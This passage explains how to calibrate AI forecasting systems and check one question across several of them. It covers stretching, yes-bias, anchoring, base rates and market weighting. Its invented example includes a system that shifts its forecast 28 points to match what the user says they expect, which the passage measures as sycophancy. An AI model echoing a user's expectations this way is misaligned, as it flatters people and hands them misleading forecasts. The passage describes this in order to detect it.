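The number a moves forecasts toward or away from 50%, and b moves them all up or down. If a is 1, b is −0.4 and there is no offset, a forecast of 50% falls to 40%, but a forecast of 4% falls only to 2.7%. The offset is an extra shift for each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a database of economic statistics. Murphy's fitting method penalises large offsets, so a source with few past questions gets an offset close to zero. This has the same effect as the weight w.

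Murphy found that the system was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from the economic database DBnomics. The formula can only partly correct this, because its offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, while correcting overconfidence requires lowering high forecasts and raising low ones. That would require a separate value of a for each source, and more past questions to estimate it.

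### Stretching cautious forecasts

Moving every forecast in the same direction can't correct hedging. The AIA Forecaster, as Alur and colleagues call their system, instead multiplies the log-odds of its forecast by √3, or about 1.73. For a probability p, this gives:

stretched forecast = p^1.73 / (p^1.73 + (1 − p)^1.73)

A forecast of 50% stays where it is, 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81% and 80% becomes 92%.

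Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own questions. It improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Estimating the best correction from other questions in the same test gave 0.1071, hardly any better. Estimating it from an older set of forecasting questions gave 0.1104, so about half of the improvement remained when the correction came from different questions. A more flexible method, which can adjust the forecasts along almost any rising curve, did worse in both cases (0.1097 and 0.1134). A correction with few adjustable parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns in a short record.

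The same stretch made another system worse. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to their GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542, and the squared error in the probabilities of opposite events rose by 61%. This happens because stretching can magnify a bias toward yes. If a system gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, stretching turns both into 67%, so the sum rises from 120% to 134%.

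Stretching helps only if a system's forecasts are too close to 50%. If an event has a true chance of 40% and a system answers 60%, the forecast is already 20 points too high, and stretching increases the error to 27 points. Stretching is most harmful when the system is overconfident. In Tao and colleagues' test, events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time, and stretching would have turned that 5% into 0.6%. The average of the four models was about as well calibrated as the market, so it didn't need stretching.

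Corrections of this kind don't add information. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* fitted a stretch and a shift to seven models' forecasts of scientific results. The correction lowered the Brier scores of the four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of the three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007, because they were already fairly well calibrated. It hardly changed how well any model's forecasts separated true hypotheses from false ones. The market's lead over the four models in Tao and colleagues' test came from being better at this kind of separation. The models' average had only about half the market's ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't, and no stretch or shift would have closed the gap.

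Developers can also retrain a model on outcomes, though this overcorrected Qwen's stock forecasts. Adding a general warning about optimism to the prompt had little effect on GPT-5.4.

### A check for a single question

Without a record, users can still find out how much of the disagreement comes from scatter, wording, their own opinions or stray numbers. Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether a new tram line will open by the end of the year. The check has four steps:

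1. Define the event exactly. Here, the line must carry paying passengers along its whole length by 31 December.
2. Write six versions of the question: a neutral one, its opposite ("Will the line still not be open on 31 December?"), one that adds "I think it will open on time", one that adds "I think it will be late", and two neutral ones labelled "Question 15" and "Question 85".
3. Put each version to each system five times. Use a new chat every time, with any memory of earlier chats switched off.
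4. Write down the average and the standard deviation of each set of five answers.

With three systems, this takes 90 chats, which is tedious by hand but practical with a short program. A minimal check, which asks each system only the neutral question and its opposite, three times each, takes 18 chats.

The table shows invented results.

| Version | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
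| Neutral question | 66% | 58% | 37% |
| Opposite question | 46% | 44% | 61% |
| "I think it will open on time" | 78% | 60% | 39% |
| "I think it will be late" | 50% | 55% | 35% |
| Labelled "Question 15" | 64% | 51% | 36% |
| Labelled "Question 85" | 68% | 65% | 38% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 4 points | 9 points | 5 points |

Scatter is the first thing to check, because it determines which of the other differences are meaningful. The standard error of the difference between two averages of five answers from the same system is the standard deviation times √(2/5), which is about 2.5 points for A, 5.7 for B and 3.2 for C. A difference of less than about twice these figures could easily be chance. System B's answers vary so much that a single one is worth little.

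Adding each system's answers to the neutral question and its opposite tests for yes-bias. The sums are 112% for A, 102% for B and 98% for C, and only A's differs clearly from 100%. A adds about 6 points to whichever outcome the question names, so its implied chance that the line opens on time is (66 + 100 − 46) / 2 = 60%. The same calculation gives 57% for B and 38% for C.

The difference between a system's answers to the hopeful and worried versions measures its sycophancy. A's answer changes by 28 points, B's by 5 and C's by 4. A's shift is far too large, because the owner gave no reasons for either opinion and has no inside knowledge of the tram line. A will mostly repeat what users say they expect. B's and C's shifts are small enough to be due to chance.

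The question labels contain no information about the tram, so any effect they have is anchoring. The anchoring index is 4 / 70 = 0.06 for A, 14 / 70 = 0.2 for B and 2 / 70 = 0.03 for C. B's change is about two and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The table allows nine such comparisons (three for each system), so there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one will exceed two standard errors by luck. Another ten runs of the two labelled versions would settle whether B's change is real.

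The three systems still disagree after correction for yes-bias. Their neutral answers ranged from 37% to 66%, and the correction narrows that range to between 38% and 60%. The remaining gap of 22 points is much too large to be scatter. The corrected forecasts average 52% with a spread of about 10 points, so the systems' typical error is at least 10 points, whichever of them is closest to the truth.

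### What to do with the remaining gap

The owner should compare the systems' sources before averaging their forecasts. In Tao and colleagues' test, changing the search service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the scores of the four models differed by only 0.027. The four services returned mostly different web pages, with about four in five pages appearing in only one service's results. The researchers also had a model examine the cases where the forecasts were much worse than the market price. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the forecasting models never received as to information they misread. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the examining model had been given the outcomes, which makes it easier to find an article that would have helped.

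Suppose only C found a notice that the safety regulator requires 12 weeks of trial running, which has not yet started. The owner can give the notice to A and B and ask again. If their forecasts fall to about 40%, A and B lacked the information, and the low forecast was the better one. If their forecasts stay near 60%, the owner should look at the assumptions A and B are making.

Comparing assumptions can reveal plain mistakes. One question in the test was whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week. All four models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if the canal ran at full capacity. Three of them still gave probabilities of 43% to 60%, while the market price was 6%. A user who asked what would have to happen for the answer to be yes would probably have noticed the problem.

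Asking another model to combine the answers does not replace searching for new evidence. When Alur and colleagues tried this without new searches, the score was 0.1168, worse than the simple average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Even with new searches, their system used the revised forecast only when the supervising model reported high confidence in the change. Discussion between systems may also help sometimes. Xu and colleagues cite research in which discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. They also cite research in which giving each model separate evidence made the models less likely to follow one another.

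The next step is to look up the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. If 7 of 20 comparable tram lines opened by the date promised at this stage, the base rate is 35%. With so few cases, its standard error is about 11 points, and it also depends on which lines the owner counts as comparable. But because the base rate comes from outcomes rather than another model's judgment, it is one of the few figures that can reveal a bias all three systems share.

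A market price or an expert forecast is another outside comparison. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts of the same events from experts, an online forecasting community and three AI forecasters, along with the AI forecasters' reasoning. Where an active market exists, its price usually deserves more weight than the AI systems' forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though the correction makes this hard to show even for a good forecaster.

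The best weight for the market price varies. On one set of questions, Alur and colleagues' forecast got a third of the weight, and adding it improved the market's score from 0.111 to 0.106. On another set, their system was better than the market, and adding the price did not help. In Tao and colleagues' test, giving the models even a fifth of the weight made the score slightly worse. If a market gave the tram line a 42% chance, weighting the systems' 52% by one-third and the price by two-thirds would produce about 45%.

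A user who wants to depart further from the market should be able to name information that the market price doesn't reflect. For example, one question was whether a new release would average more than 90 in critics' reviews. The day after release, scores above 90 appeared online, where anyone could check them. The models raised their forecasts sharply while the market price stayed below 50%, and the models were right.

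If the gap remains after all this, it is more honest to give a wider range. The shop owner could say "about 45%, and reasonable estimates run from 38% to 60%". If the owner would make the same decision at both ends of that range, they don't need to settle the disagreement. If not, it may be worth waiting for the trial runs to begin.

When systems forecast a quantity, their disagreement adds to each system's own uncertainty. Suppose three systems expect a project to cost £40 million, £44 million and £54 million, each with a standard deviation of £5 million. The average estimate is £46 million and the standard deviation between the estimates is about £5.9 million, so the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 5.9²), or about £7.7 million. Quoting one system's £5 million would understate the uncertainty by about a third.

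### Why a clean result is not proof

The check can't detect a bias that all the systems share. Suppose all three learned from the same optimistic press releases, and each one's implied estimate of the chance that the tram line opens on time is 15 points too high. Every sum, shift and gap in the table would be the same as it is now. Even the wider range might miss the true chance, since it reflects only the differences between systems.

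Passing the check doesn't make a forecast right either. System C did best on the check, but that shows only that its answers are steady. It may have found the decisive notice, or it may have confused the line with one in another city.

The surest way to find a shared bias is to compare a long record of forecasts with the outcomes. A user who regularly asks for forecasts should therefore save the neutral answers, with the date and exact wording, before each event resolves.
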